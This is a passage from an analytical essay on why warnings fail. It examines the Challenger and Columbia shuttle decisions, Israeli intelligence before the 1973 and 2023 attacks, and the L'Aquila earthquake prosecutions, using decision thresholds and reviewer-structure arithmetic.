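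Reversing the burden of proof greatly changes how likely a disaster must be to justify a warning. Here a warning meant delaying the launch, and a false alarm would have meant delaying it when the seals would have held. Suppose that losing a shuttle and seven people is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay (surely an underestimate for a delay of a day or two). NASA should then have waited if waiting would have removed even a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. Someone who demands 99 percent certainty of disaster before delaying is treating a needless delay as 99 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, which presumably nobody at the meeting believed.

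Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used only data from before the accident, but included the flights with no seal damage, which the argument about the two sooty flights had left out. They put the chance at about 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. Waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, more than a hundred times what was needed to justify a delay. Yet the odds were still nearly seven to one that Challenger would survive the cold, so no engineer could have proved that it wouldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six joints held.

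Thiokol had first suggested, that afternoon, waiting until noon or later, which would have delayed the launch by a few hours. Mulloy's concern about a standing limit of 53°F was reasonable, since it would have affected every winter launch, but NASA could have delayed this flight and debated the limit afterwards. It had called off a launch that same day because of crosswinds, apparently without asking anyone to prove that the wind would cause a crash. NASA had limits for wind but none for joint temperature, so someone had to argue for a delay because of the cold and take the blame for it.

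A warning that people act on in time can look exactly like a false alarm. If NASA had waited and Challenger had flown safely on a warm day, nobody would have known whether the cold would have destroyed it, so anyone who had persuaded NASA to wait could hardly have been proved right.

### Boisjoly and McDonald afterwards

Both men told the Commission what had happened, and both suffered for it. Thiokol took away McDonald's responsibilities. After protests from the Commission and a threat in Congress to the company's contracts, it reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Managers shut Boisjoly out, and colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave later in 1986 and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his conduct, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

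Both men were punished for describing the warning in public, even though it was right. Colleagues who watched might have concluded that being right was no protection. In the formula for the private threshold, r, the reward for being right, can therefore be negative. If being right brings a loss as large as m, the penalty for silence, the two cancel out and the threshold reaches 100 percent, so a person has nothing to gain by warning, however strong the evidence.

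All of this happened after the teleconference, so it cannot explain the silence at the end of the call. Boisjoly said he had stated his view and accepted management's right to decide. Robert Ebeling, the engineer who had called the first meeting about the cold, did not confront the managers that night. Ten years later, according to the Online Ethics Center, he said on television that he felt he should have done more.

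### Columbia and the missing photographs

Eighty-two seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit its left wing. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days. When it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through a hole in the wing's front edge and melted the structure inside, and all seven astronauts died.

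The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the decisions made during the flight, in an account that Spaceflight Now reprinted. Engineers and managers asked three times for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The head of the photo group asked on the second day. On the sixth, a contractor's manager made an informal enquiry, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team analysing the impact, e-mailed a request to a manager in his own engineering department.

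Two NASA managers had begun to arrange the photographs when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. None did. She did not ask the team analysing the impact, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Another manager told a co-chair of that team that NASA would seek photographs only for a "mandatory need", but most of the team's members could not say what this meant. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the photographs they needed to assess it. The board concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof.

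Columbia's engineers asked for less than Thiokol's had. They said only that they could not tell whether the wing was badly damaged, and they asked for photographs. These would have distinguished a damaged wing from a sound one and so raised the whole ROC curve, meaning that more real damage could be detected at any given rate of false alarms. Taking them would have required turning the shuttle and interrupting some experiments.

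Ham gave another reason, according to notes the board obtained: nothing could be done about any damage. If that were true, the photographs would have been useless, like the X-ray in Baron and Hershey's experiment that could not change the treatment. But nobody had investigated whether anything could be done. NASA engineers who studied the question after the accident thought that another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have reached the crew if preparations had begun early and nothing had gone wrong. The journalist Furniss wrote, while the board was still at work, that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome.

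The engineers also weakened their own case. Their computer model, Crater, predicted that the foam would penetrate all the way through the heat-shield tiles. They discounted this because the model usually overstated damage, although its makers had calibrated it on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. On 24 January they reported that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain it was. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the management team heard only about three minutes of it.

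### Habit, pressure and fear

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years working in NASA's records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers believed the launch was safe and broke no rule. This contradicts an account often given, in which they knew the danger and gave way to the schedule. Vaughan called the process that led them to think the launch was safe the normalisation of deviance. Gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and recommended flying. Similar damage then counted as within experience, and slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed only a small step beyond it. By January 1986, erosion of the rings was no longer classed as an anomaly, so managers did not have to report it as one.

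Much of the testimony suggests that managers saw the seal problem as routine. Mulloy said that he had violated no launch criterion and needed no waiver, and that managers at his level routinely settled such problems. Hardy thought the discussion was much like many earlier ones. Aldrich, however, told the Commission that the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems upwards. Whether anyone broke a rule therefore depends on whether the seal was a critical problem, and after years of safe returns the managers had come to believe that it wasn't.

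Those returns were weak evidence. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 successes would still happen 38 percent of the time.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also applied Vaughan's explanation to the foam. Foam had come off on earlier flights and caused only damage that could be repaired, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. Paté-Cornell had warned NASA about it in 1990. She and a student, Paul Fischbeck, estimated that damage to the tiles had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on any flight, and identified foam from the tank as one danger. NASA used their map of the most critical tiles for inspections but did not change other procedures. A contractor later redid the calculation by counting tiles lost in flight instead of tiles found to be badly glued. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000.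 It rose back to about 1 in 1,000 after two more were lost. Her study did not examine the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, where the foam made the hole in 2003, so she had not predicted this accident.

Habit explains why NASA's managers saw so little danger, but it explains less well why Thiokol's managers accepted their engineers' advice at nine o'clock and rejected it by eleven. Mason said the one new point from the private discussion was that rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them. He also said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Boisjoly thought management was under great pressure to launch, and the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason had an obvious reason to play down Marshall's influence, so the Commission's reading seems more likely.

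The evidence of fear is better for Columbia. Members of the team analysing the impact told investigators that they expected ridicule from peers and managers if they contradicted the accepted view. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal of images "bordering on irresponsible", but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. After NASA cancelled the request for images, one of its liaison officers thanked the military and asked for help ensuring that such requests did not "spin the community up" again. The rebuke was mild, but the officer was treating the request as a false alarm while it was still unknown whether the impact had caused serious damage.

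Lower personal penalties for speaking up might therefore have led engineers to warn more forcefully about Columbia in 2003. They would probably have changed little before the Challenger launch in 1986, because the engineers had already objected as forcefully as they could. NASA needed a rule that an unresolved doubt would delay the launch.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Even without pressure, a warning can fail because too many people have to agree with it. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the general problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), using decisions about whether to accept a project. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each reviewer in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

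The same applies to warnings. Suppose three reviewers each forward 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones, and judge independently. If all three must agree, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of true warnings get through, along with 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of false ones. If one is enough, a true warning is stopped only when all three reject it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, so 99 percent of true warnings get through, along with 49 percent of false ones. The last column of the table assumes that one warning in 100 is true and gives the range in which each rule does the least harm of the three.

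| Who must agree | True warnings that survive | False warnings that survive | Best when a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.8% | less than about 25 |
| Any two | 90% | 10% | about 25 to 400 |
| Any one | 99% | 49% | more than about 400 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, one reviewer should be enough to pass a warning on. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 warnings are true. Requiring reviewers to be unanimous would lose 49 of the true warnings and let through 79 false alarms. Letting any reviewer pass a warning on would lose about one true warning and let through some 4,800 false alarms.

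The political scientist Larry Heimann applied this reasoning to NASA's launch decisions in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). Reviewers in series make the decision more cautious, because any one of them can stop an unsafe flight, while reviewers in parallel protect against needless delays. Heimann argued that changes in NASA's organisation had made needless delays less likely and unsafe launches more likely.

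On paper, a refusal at any stage of NASA's launch review should have stopped the flight. The contractor certified its hardware first, and then three levels of NASA management gave their approval. But the engineers' objection could reach the top only if Thiokol's managers accepted it, then Mulloy and his superior, then Aldrich, and Thiokol's managers stopped it.

The percentages in the table depend on the reviewers judging independently. If all three always agree, they are no better than one reviewer, and 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones get through under every rule. Even if they share a single opinion only half the time and judge independently otherwise, letting any one of them pass a warning on loses 10 percent of true warnings instead of 0.8 percent.

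NASA's reviewers were far from independent. On the morning of Challenger's launch, the director of Marshall heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it, and he saw the signed recommendation to launch. He was reviewing his subordinates' conclusion without most of the evidence. During Columbia's flight, several senior managers relied on the same tile expert, who was not an expert on the carbon panels. He told them that the damage was only a maintenance matter. When asked about photographs, NASA's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the shuttle's managers.

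In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for every launch, so that it could stop a flight on its own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this proposal imperfect but agreed that somebody independent needed such power. It also found that NASA's safety staff got much of their funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. It recommended that a separate technical authority verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

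## Israeli intelligence in 1973 and 2023: a costly false alarm and two surprise attacks

When engineers doubt a rocket, managers can postpone the launch and investigate. A government that suspects its neighbours of preparing an attack cannot postpone the attack, so it has to call up its soldiers, perhaps for nothing, or leave them at home. Israel faced this choice twice in 1973. In the spring it called up some of its reserves, and no attack came. In October it hesitated, and Egypt and Syria took it by surprise. The evidence that the false alarm caused the surprise is weaker than it first appears.

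### An army of reservists

In 1973, reservists made up 80 percent of the Israeli army, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence failure. They had civilian jobs and could fight only after the army recalled them, equipped them and moved them to the front. In *Surprise Attack*, the Israeli colonel Chorev (1996) adds that Israel has no strategic depth. Its vital centres are so close to the borders that the army cannot retreat while it waits for the reserves.

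The standing forces were meant to hold the line for a day or two. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks would have to stop 1,400 Syrian tanks. Along the Suez Canal, 450 soldiers in 16 small forts faced five Egyptian infantry divisions.

Military intelligence was therefore supposed to give at least two days' warning of an attack. In 1972 it promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely, and the General Staff planned accordingly. A service can keep such a promise only if it accepts many false alarms or has evidence that almost perfectly distinguishes an exercise from an attack. Chorev points out that nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check whether they could keep it. The Agranat Commission, which the government appointed after the war to investigate the failure, concluded that there had been no grounds for an absolute guarantee.

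### The alert of spring 1973

Israel's best source in Egypt was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Nasser. Marwan sold secrets to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In April 1973 he sent his code word for imminent war. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, flew to London, where Marwan told him that Egypt would attack in mid-May.

Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, disagreed. He and Aryeh Shalev, who ran his research department, told the cabinet there was a "very low probability" of an attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, did not accept this estimate and ordered a partial mobilisation, known as Blue-White. The Egyptians finished their exercise in May without attacking.

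Critics called the mobilisation expensive and unnecessary. It is sometimes said to have cost about 11 million dollars, a figure that is unconfirmed but useful for a rough calculation. If it is right, and being caught unprepared would cost Israel 1.1 billion dollars more than fighting the same war with its reserves in place, the warning threshold is a probability of war of about 1 percent. (The 1.1 billion is probably far too low, as it hardly counts the lives lost.) If the mobilisation cost five times as much, the threshold is still only about 5 percent. Elazar could have agreed with Zeira that war was unlikely and still have been right to call up the reserves.

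People gave Zeira credit for having been right, and according to Chorev the episode strengthened the leaders' belief in his view of Egypt. They had little reason to trust him more, because no attack came that spring to show whether he could recognise a real one. An officer who dismisses every war scare will be right about all the scares that come to nothing. Suppose a skilled analyst dismisses 95 out of 100 false scares, while a complacent one dismisses all 100 and would dismiss a real attack as well. If Zeira was equally likely to be either, one correct dismissal should have lowered the probability that he was the skilled one from 50 percent to just under 49 percent.

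The episode may also have changed Zeira's priorities. The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Chorev cites, argues that Zeira became more concerned with avoiding another costly alert than with warning of war. Bar-Joseph is a severe critic of Zeira, but Zeira's conduct in the autumn is consistent with this reading of his motives.

### The warnings of September and October

On the night of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to meet the prime minister, Golda Meir, although their countries were formally at war. He told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in, but he had no date. Zeira and Shalev dismissed his warning as vague and probably guesswork.

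Zussia Keniezer, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the Jordan desk, had listened to the conversation through earphones. He told Shalev that Hussein's message meant war with both Egypt and Syria soon. Shalev called him an "alarmist" and refused to hear his assessment. Milliken's interviewees feared this kind of label, but Keniezer had already given his warning when Shalev applied it.

The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also doubted that war was coming, but he visited the Golan the next day and ordered reinforcements from the Seventh Armored Brigade. These eventually doubled the number of Israeli tanks there, and Brookings credits his decision with saving the Golan. Moving part of the standing army costs much less than taking reservists away from their jobs, so Dayan could justify it even though he thought war too unlikely to warrant a mobilisation.

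At a meeting with Meir on 3 October, Shalev had to explain alarming aerial photographs. Since the spring, Syria had gone from 250 tanks near the front to 850, and from two batteries of anti-aircraft missiles to 31. Shalev said that the Syrians probably feared an Israeli attack and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. He reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

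Then the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers and diplomats out of Egypt and Syria. Israel intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets were leaving because they expected an attack on Israel. Zeira admitted the evacuation troubled him, but on 5 October his directorate still rated the probability of war as "low" in a 43-paragraph appraisal. Dayan approved the highest alert for the regular army and air force that day, but he did not call up the reserves.

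Marwan had used his code word again, and Zamir met him in London late that evening. Marwan expected the attack at 6 p.m. the next day, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Zamir's message reached Israel at 3:40 a.m. on 6 October. Dayan opposed a general mobilisation based on this warning and wanted to call up only some reservists. At a cabinet meeting at 9 a.m., Meir ordered a larger call-up and ruled out a pre-emptive air strike on the Arab armies. Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. Israel won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died.

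Zeira told the Agranat Commission that he could best help the chief of staff by giving "the clearest and sharpest estimate possible". A clear estimate is useful if it includes a number, because "low probability" may mean one chance in a thousand or one in ten. With a warning threshold near 1 percent, a one-in-ten chance would justify immediate mobilisation, while a one-in-a-thousand chance would not. Meir seems to have taken the phrase as an answer to whether she should act. If Zeira had told her the chance was 5 percent, she could have accepted his judgement about Egypt and still called up the reserves.

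### Whether the spring alarm caused the October surprise

According to the cry-wolf explanation, the wasted mobilisation made Israel's leaders less responsive to the next warning. At the decisive meeting, Shalev did cite the spring false alarm to discourage a response. But a false alarm that damages trust should damage trust in its source most. Marwan had raised the alarm in April, yet in October his word persuaded the leaders to start calling up reserves within hours, after they had discounted Hussein's warning, the photographs and the Soviet evacuation.

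Zeira's estimate also predates the alarm. At the end of 1972, military intelligence put the probability that Egypt would try to cross the canal in 1973 at "close to zero". This was based on a theory, which Israelis later called the conception, that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles to counter the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Much of the theory came from Marwan's own reports, and it had been accurate. But President Sadat of Egypt changed his mind and decided to cross the canal and advance only a few miles, under the cover of ground-based anti-aircraft missiles. Marwan reported the change after April, according to Brookings. Zamir later said he had passed such information on, which Zeira denied. In August, Egypt also received Scuds, one of the two weapons it was expected to wait for.

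The conception explains Zeira's optimism in both April and October, but not why Elazar overruled him the first time and deferred to him the second. The false alarm may well have mattered, since critics had attacked Elazar for the earlier mobilisation. Another explanation involves listening devices that Israel had planted on telephone and cable lines in Egypt.

The few people who knew about these devices called them the insurance policy. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the devices had indicated in May that Egypt was only holding a drill, which convinced senior commanders that they could give 48 hours' warning of a real war. During the week before the October attack, several of Zeira's subordinates asked him to switch them on. He refused, partly because the Egyptians might find them and partly because he was sure there would be no war, even though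 the devices were meant to show whether that estimate was wrong.

Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. The commander of the listening unit recalled Elazar saying that he had twice asked Zeira whether all sources were in use and that Zeira had said yes. If that is true, Elazar had a good reason to stay calm. Suppose he thought there was a 10 percent chance of war and, if war was coming, an 80 percent chance that the devices would pick up the preparations. Hearing nothing from them would lower his estimate to about 2 percent. But because the devices were off, their silence gave no information about whether war was coming, and his estimate should have stayed at 10 percent.

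Zeira says in his defence that the devices ran for more than nine hours from the Thursday night before the war and picked up nothing of value. A former officer of his directorate says this was only a technical check. The historian Yigal Kipnis sides with Zeira and adds that the Egyptians sent the final order to attack in paper envelopes, which no bug on a telephone line could have caught. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for electronic intelligence on the Egyptian front, also doubts that the devices would have changed much. So they might not have prevented the surprise even if Zeira had switched them on in time. Elazar, however, mistakenly believed that they were working. He had an obvious interest in claiming to have believed this, but Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the commission that he too had been completely certain of it.

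Egypt also worked hard to mislead Israel. It announced an exercise for 1 to 7 October and hid the truth from its own troops. Of the prisoners Israel later questioned, 95 percent had learned of the war only on the morning it began. The deception was more effective because earlier exercises, including the one in the spring, had ended peacefully. But it cannot explain why Israel discounted the Soviet evacuation, and Chorev concludes that Israel mostly deceived itself.

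Israel's leaders believed in October that the spring alarm had been false, but some have claimed that Egypt did mean to attack in May and postponed it. If so, Elazar's mobilisation might even have helped to prevent a war. Egypt did leave artillery, missiles and bridging equipment near the canal when the exercise ended. But Chorev writes that the crisis was not part of Sadat's plan, and a joint attack in May would have been premature. Syria had fewer than a third as many tanks near the front as it had in October, and Egyptian and Syrian commanders did not meet to agree on their plan until August. Sadat may have considered an earlier date, but this hardly affects the cry-wolf explanation, which depends on what Israel's leaders believed.

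The spring alarm probably contributed to the surprise in October by giving Zeira and his listening devices a reputation they had not earned. There is less evidence that people had grown tired of warnings. Researchers cannot measure that kind of fatigue from one war, but tornado warnings are common enough for them to try.

### The devil's advocate

The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the head of the Egyptian desk. It also recommended ending Elazar's term, and he lost his post over the failure to anticipate the October attack. Critics had already blamed him for a false alarm in May.

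Punishing analysts for missing a threat gives their successors a reason to warn more readily. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to begin making peace, Israeli military intelligence still suspected the visit was part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, who later headed the agency, said in 2013 that the trauma of 1973 had made its analysts hesitant and overcautious.

The commission also wanted to end military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates, so it proposed that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis in parallel. Inside military intelligence, Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, created a Review Department whose staff argue against the prevailing assessment. Most people call it the Devil's Advocate. Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the director of military intelligence, so the officers whose work it criticises cannot block its papers.

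If such a unit would argue that war is coming whatever the evidence, its warning alone is not evidence of war. Readers can still learn from its specific arguments, but only if they take the time to read them and are willing to change their minds. The unit also cannot raise an alert or call up reservists.

Adding agencies does not help much either when they defer to each other. In 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon in alliance with the Phalangists, a Christian militia that the Mossad had cultivated for years and come to trust. Phalangist fighters then massacred Palestinians in two refugee camps. An official inquiry, the Kahan Commission, found that the head of military intelligence had avoided his responsibility to assess the danger of a massacre. According to Brookings, he did not offer a second opinion because he did not want to clash with the Mossad and the defence minister.

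### The observers and the sergeant

On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostage. As in 1973, people of fairly low rank had seen the danger. The army's border observers, mostly young women who watch camera feeds from the fence, had reported training exercises, approaches to the fence and other unusual activity before the attack, in which many of them died.

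One of the most explicit warnings came from a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack and named it Jericho Wall. In late September or early October, the sergeant, known publicly as V, wrote to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and other senior officers that Hamas forces had practised the plan and could carry it out when ordered. V compared the e-mail to blowing a shofar, the ram's horn with which a watchman in the book of Ezekiel warns of an approaching army. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) also quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

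Hanauer and Connell's study, from an American non-profit institute that works for the US government, found that Israeli leaders believed Hamas was content to govern Gaza and incapable of a large attack. Officers interpreted Hamas's military activity as a show or an aspiration. The study also concluded that a rigid hierarchy led officials to stifle dissent, especially from female observers and analysts.

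Some observers and their families have gone further, alleging that officers threatened them with disciplinary action if they kept raising the matter. No independent Israeli commission has examined this testimony. The army, the police and the security services have mostly investigated themselves (Busheri, 2026, *IDF silencing female observers again on Gaza threat, watchdog warns*). After the 1973 war, by contrast, the Agranat Commission questioned the people involved while their memories were fresh, so even the strongest conclusions about 2023 have weaker evidence behind them than those about 1973.

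If officers did make such threats, the threats did not stop the warnings we know about. The observers kept reporting, and what V wrote was clearly not a routine update. Threats may have suppressed other warnings that left no record, but the known ones failed because the officers who received them did not believe them or did not pass them on. To judge those officers fairly, we would also need to know how many equally alarming reports had proved wrong. The cry-wolf explanation has even less support for 2023 than for 1973, because there is no sign that an expensive mobilisation had made leaders wary of another. Repeated Hamas exercises may have made each new one look harmless, as repeated foam strikes did at NASA.

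Israel still had a formal procedure for dissent in 2023, the Devil's Advocate. But according to Hanauer and Connell, the services had few methods for credibly challenging an accepted view, and senior leaders considered alternative analyses too late. Warnings often travelled through informal channels and reached too few people. The other main agencies, the Mossad and the domestic security service Shin Bet, had collected little of note on Hamas's plans, so military intelligence was again close to being the only reviewer, half a century after Agranat.

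### Dismissals and new claims of silencing

Ten days after the attack, Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, accepted full responsibility for the intelligence failure. He resigned in 2024. In November 2025, after a panel of former officers had reviewed the army's internal investigations, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed Haliva and several other senior officers from reserve service. Like the removals of 1974, these dismissals increase the penalty future commanders can expect for missing an attack, but they do little to help an observer whose commander dislikes being contradicted.

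In August 2026 the October Council, a group founded by families of people whom Hamas killed or abducted, claimed in a report that commanders were silencing observers again. One mother said her daughter sees danger on her screens and "receives threats and silencing", according to Ynet's *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*. A former senior official said that people express doubts in the corridors but become cautious once the meeting starts. Ynet also reports that many of the council's informants asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from commanders or damage to their careers.

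Some observers had given up because nobody listened. A mother quoted in Ynet's *האזהרה מחזרה לקונספציה* (2026) said that when her daughter, a former observer in the West Bank, called for troops, they came late or not at all. The daughter dropped her plan to train as a commander because she saw no point in it. In terms of the private threshold formula, she had concluded that q, the chance of being heeded, was close to zero.

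This testimony deserves attention, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Much of it comes from anonymous people or from mothers repeating what their daughters told them, and the council, which is campaigning for a state inquiry, chose what to publish. Neither Ynet nor Busheri reports any army response to the claim of silencing.

The prime minister's office replied to a related complaint earlier that month. Observers had told Israeli television that Hamas was testing the Yellow Line, which separates the part of Gaza under Israeli control from the rest, and that permission to fire came too slowly. According to *IDF lookouts warn of Hamas activity along Gaza's yellow line* (Weiss, 2026), the office said that politicians were not holding the army back and that Zamir had clarified the rules for opening fire. This reply does not address whether commanders threaten observers who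 report problems. An independent inquiry could compare the observers' logs with what their commanders passed on, although a threat made in person would probably not appear in either.

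## L'Aquila 2009: one man charged for alarm, seven convicted for reassurance

The Israeli officers who missed the attacks of 1973 and 2023 lost their posts. In Italy, a court sentenced seven scientists and officials to six years in prison over assurances given to the public before the earthquake of 6 April 2009, which killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila. Higher courts later cleared six of the seven. Shortly before the earthquake, the authorities had also threatened to prosecute a man for predicting one, so people risked prosecution both for warning the public and for reassuring it.

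### A radon warning for Sulmona

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009. Seismologists call such a series a swarm if no single shock stands out. From February, the media reported that Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso physics laboratory, was predicting larger shocks. He had built his own detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and believed that more of it escaped when rock began to crack before an earthquake. His institute did not back the predictions.

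The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, ten scientists whom the Italian government appointed after the disaster, reported in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) that at least two of Giuliani's warnings, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The second came just after a magnitude 3.9 shock at Sulmona, a town about 50 km from L'Aquila. Giuliani warned that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near Sulmona. The warning leaked, and some residents fled.

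Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had already lost patience with Giuliani. In a wiretapped telephone call on 12 March, which the left-wing newspaper l'Unità published, an aide told Bertolaso that Giuliani was forecasting a devastating earthquake for that night. Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for *procurato allarme*, the crime of causing a false alarm. After the Sulmona warning, Bertolaso told journalists that the state would prosecute.

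### A meeting to reassure the public

On 30 March an earthquake of about magnitude 4, the strongest so far, shook L'Aquila. Bertolaso called the Major Risks Commission, a group of scientists who advise his department, to a meeting there the next day. Four of its members came, along with the director of the national earthquake centre, two officials from the department, the mayor and other local representatives.

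According to the minutes, the meeting was called because of the shock, but Bertolaso had given a local official a different reason. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), by Thomas Jordan, the American seismologist who chaired the international commission, quotes a second recorded call, made before the experts met. In it, Bertolaso said the meeting was "more of a media operation", meant to reassure the public. He said the experts would explain that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

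It was also bad science. According to Mora (2014), in *La sentencia sobre el terremoto del 6 de abril de 2009*, it would take about 900 shocks of magnitude 4.3 to release as much energy as the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed.

Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, used the same argument in a television interview just before the meeting. In the best-known version, he said there was no danger and people should have a glass of wine. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) includes a fuller transcript. Dolce was one of the seven defendants. De Bernardinis said people should stay alert without being anxious, because they lived in earthquake country. But he also said that there was no danger, as he had told the mayor of Sulmona, and that scientists kept telling him the continuous discharge of energy was favourable. The interviewer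 proposed the wine, and De Bernardinis agreed and named a local variety. The interview aired after the meeting with no mention that he had recorded it beforehand, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' verdict.

The experts themselves were more careful. According to their minutes, a swarm of small shocks is not a reliable sign of a large one, nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, and the only defence is stronger buildings and better preparation. Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said a major earthquake was improbable but did not rule it out. These statements were correct, although Jordan thinks few seismologists would call them complete.

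Jordan argues that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. They could not know, but they wanted to contradict a man who seemed to be saying yes, and the public heard no. He calls this an "anti-alarm", a categorical statement that no large earthquake will happen. Discrediting the radon readings removed one reason to expect an earthquake, but the swarm was a better reason and it remained. The authorities could have said that Giuliani's method was unproven, but that a large earthquake was more likely than usual, though still very unlikely, and that people in weak buildings should take particular care.

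The recorded calls are good evidence of what Bertolaso wanted, but they don't show that the scientists shared his aim. The shock of 30 March would have justified a meeting even if Giuliani had never made a prediction, so L'Unità's conclusion that Bertolaso convened the scientists to silence a nuisance is probably too simple.

An anti-alarm can do more harm than silence because it may lead people to abandon precautions they would otherwise have taken. Many families in this part of Italy traditionally spend the night outdoors after a strong shock. A magnitude 3.9 shock came shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April. Vincenzo Vittorini, whose story Jordan retells, discussed with his wife and frightened nine-year-old daughter whether to leave their apartment. He remembered hearing officials say that each shock made a large one less likely, and he persuaded them to stay. The earthquake struck at 3:32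 a.m., and the building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter. Many other people heeded the shocks that night, and the death toll could have been much higher if they had not, according to PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* (2019).

### What the courts decided

The case against Giuliani never reached trial. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that a judge in Sulmona closed it at the prosecutor's request. According to Giuliani's lawyer, the judge reasoned that the crime applies only when the danger does not exist, and that the radon readings and the shocks meant no one could rule out the danger of an earthquake. Giuliani said he had never announced a destructive earthquake for the Sulmona area.

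If the lawyer's account is accurate, this is a fairly sensible way to treat false alarms, since warning of a small but real risk would not be a crime just because nothing happened. But the lawyer also said that scientists generally considered Giuliani's line of research reliable, which is not what the international commission found.

In June 2010, prosecutors in L'Aquila accused the four commission members and the three others of manslaughter. The indictment alleged that they had made a superficial assessment and given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Physics World's *Scientists face trial over L'Aquila quake* (2010) reported that more than 5,000 researchers signed a letter of protest. Many of them mistakenly believed the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

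Three courts reached the following conclusions, as Di Bucci and colleagues describe them:

- In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven. He treated the meeting as an official session of the commission, with a duty to assess the risk and inform the public properly. By his reckoning, 29 of the dead would normally have fled their homes after the smaller shocks but stayed inside because of the reassurances. Besides the prison terms, which were suspended until the final ruling, he banned the seven from public office for life and ordered them to pay about €8 million to the victims' families.
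- In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted six of them. It agreed that official reassurance had led some of the victims to stay indoors, but it blamed only De Bernardinis, for the interview, and cut his sentence to two years. It held that Billi should have judged the scientists by the science of the time, which in its view gave no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk.
- In November 2015, the Supreme Court confirmed the appeal court's judgment.

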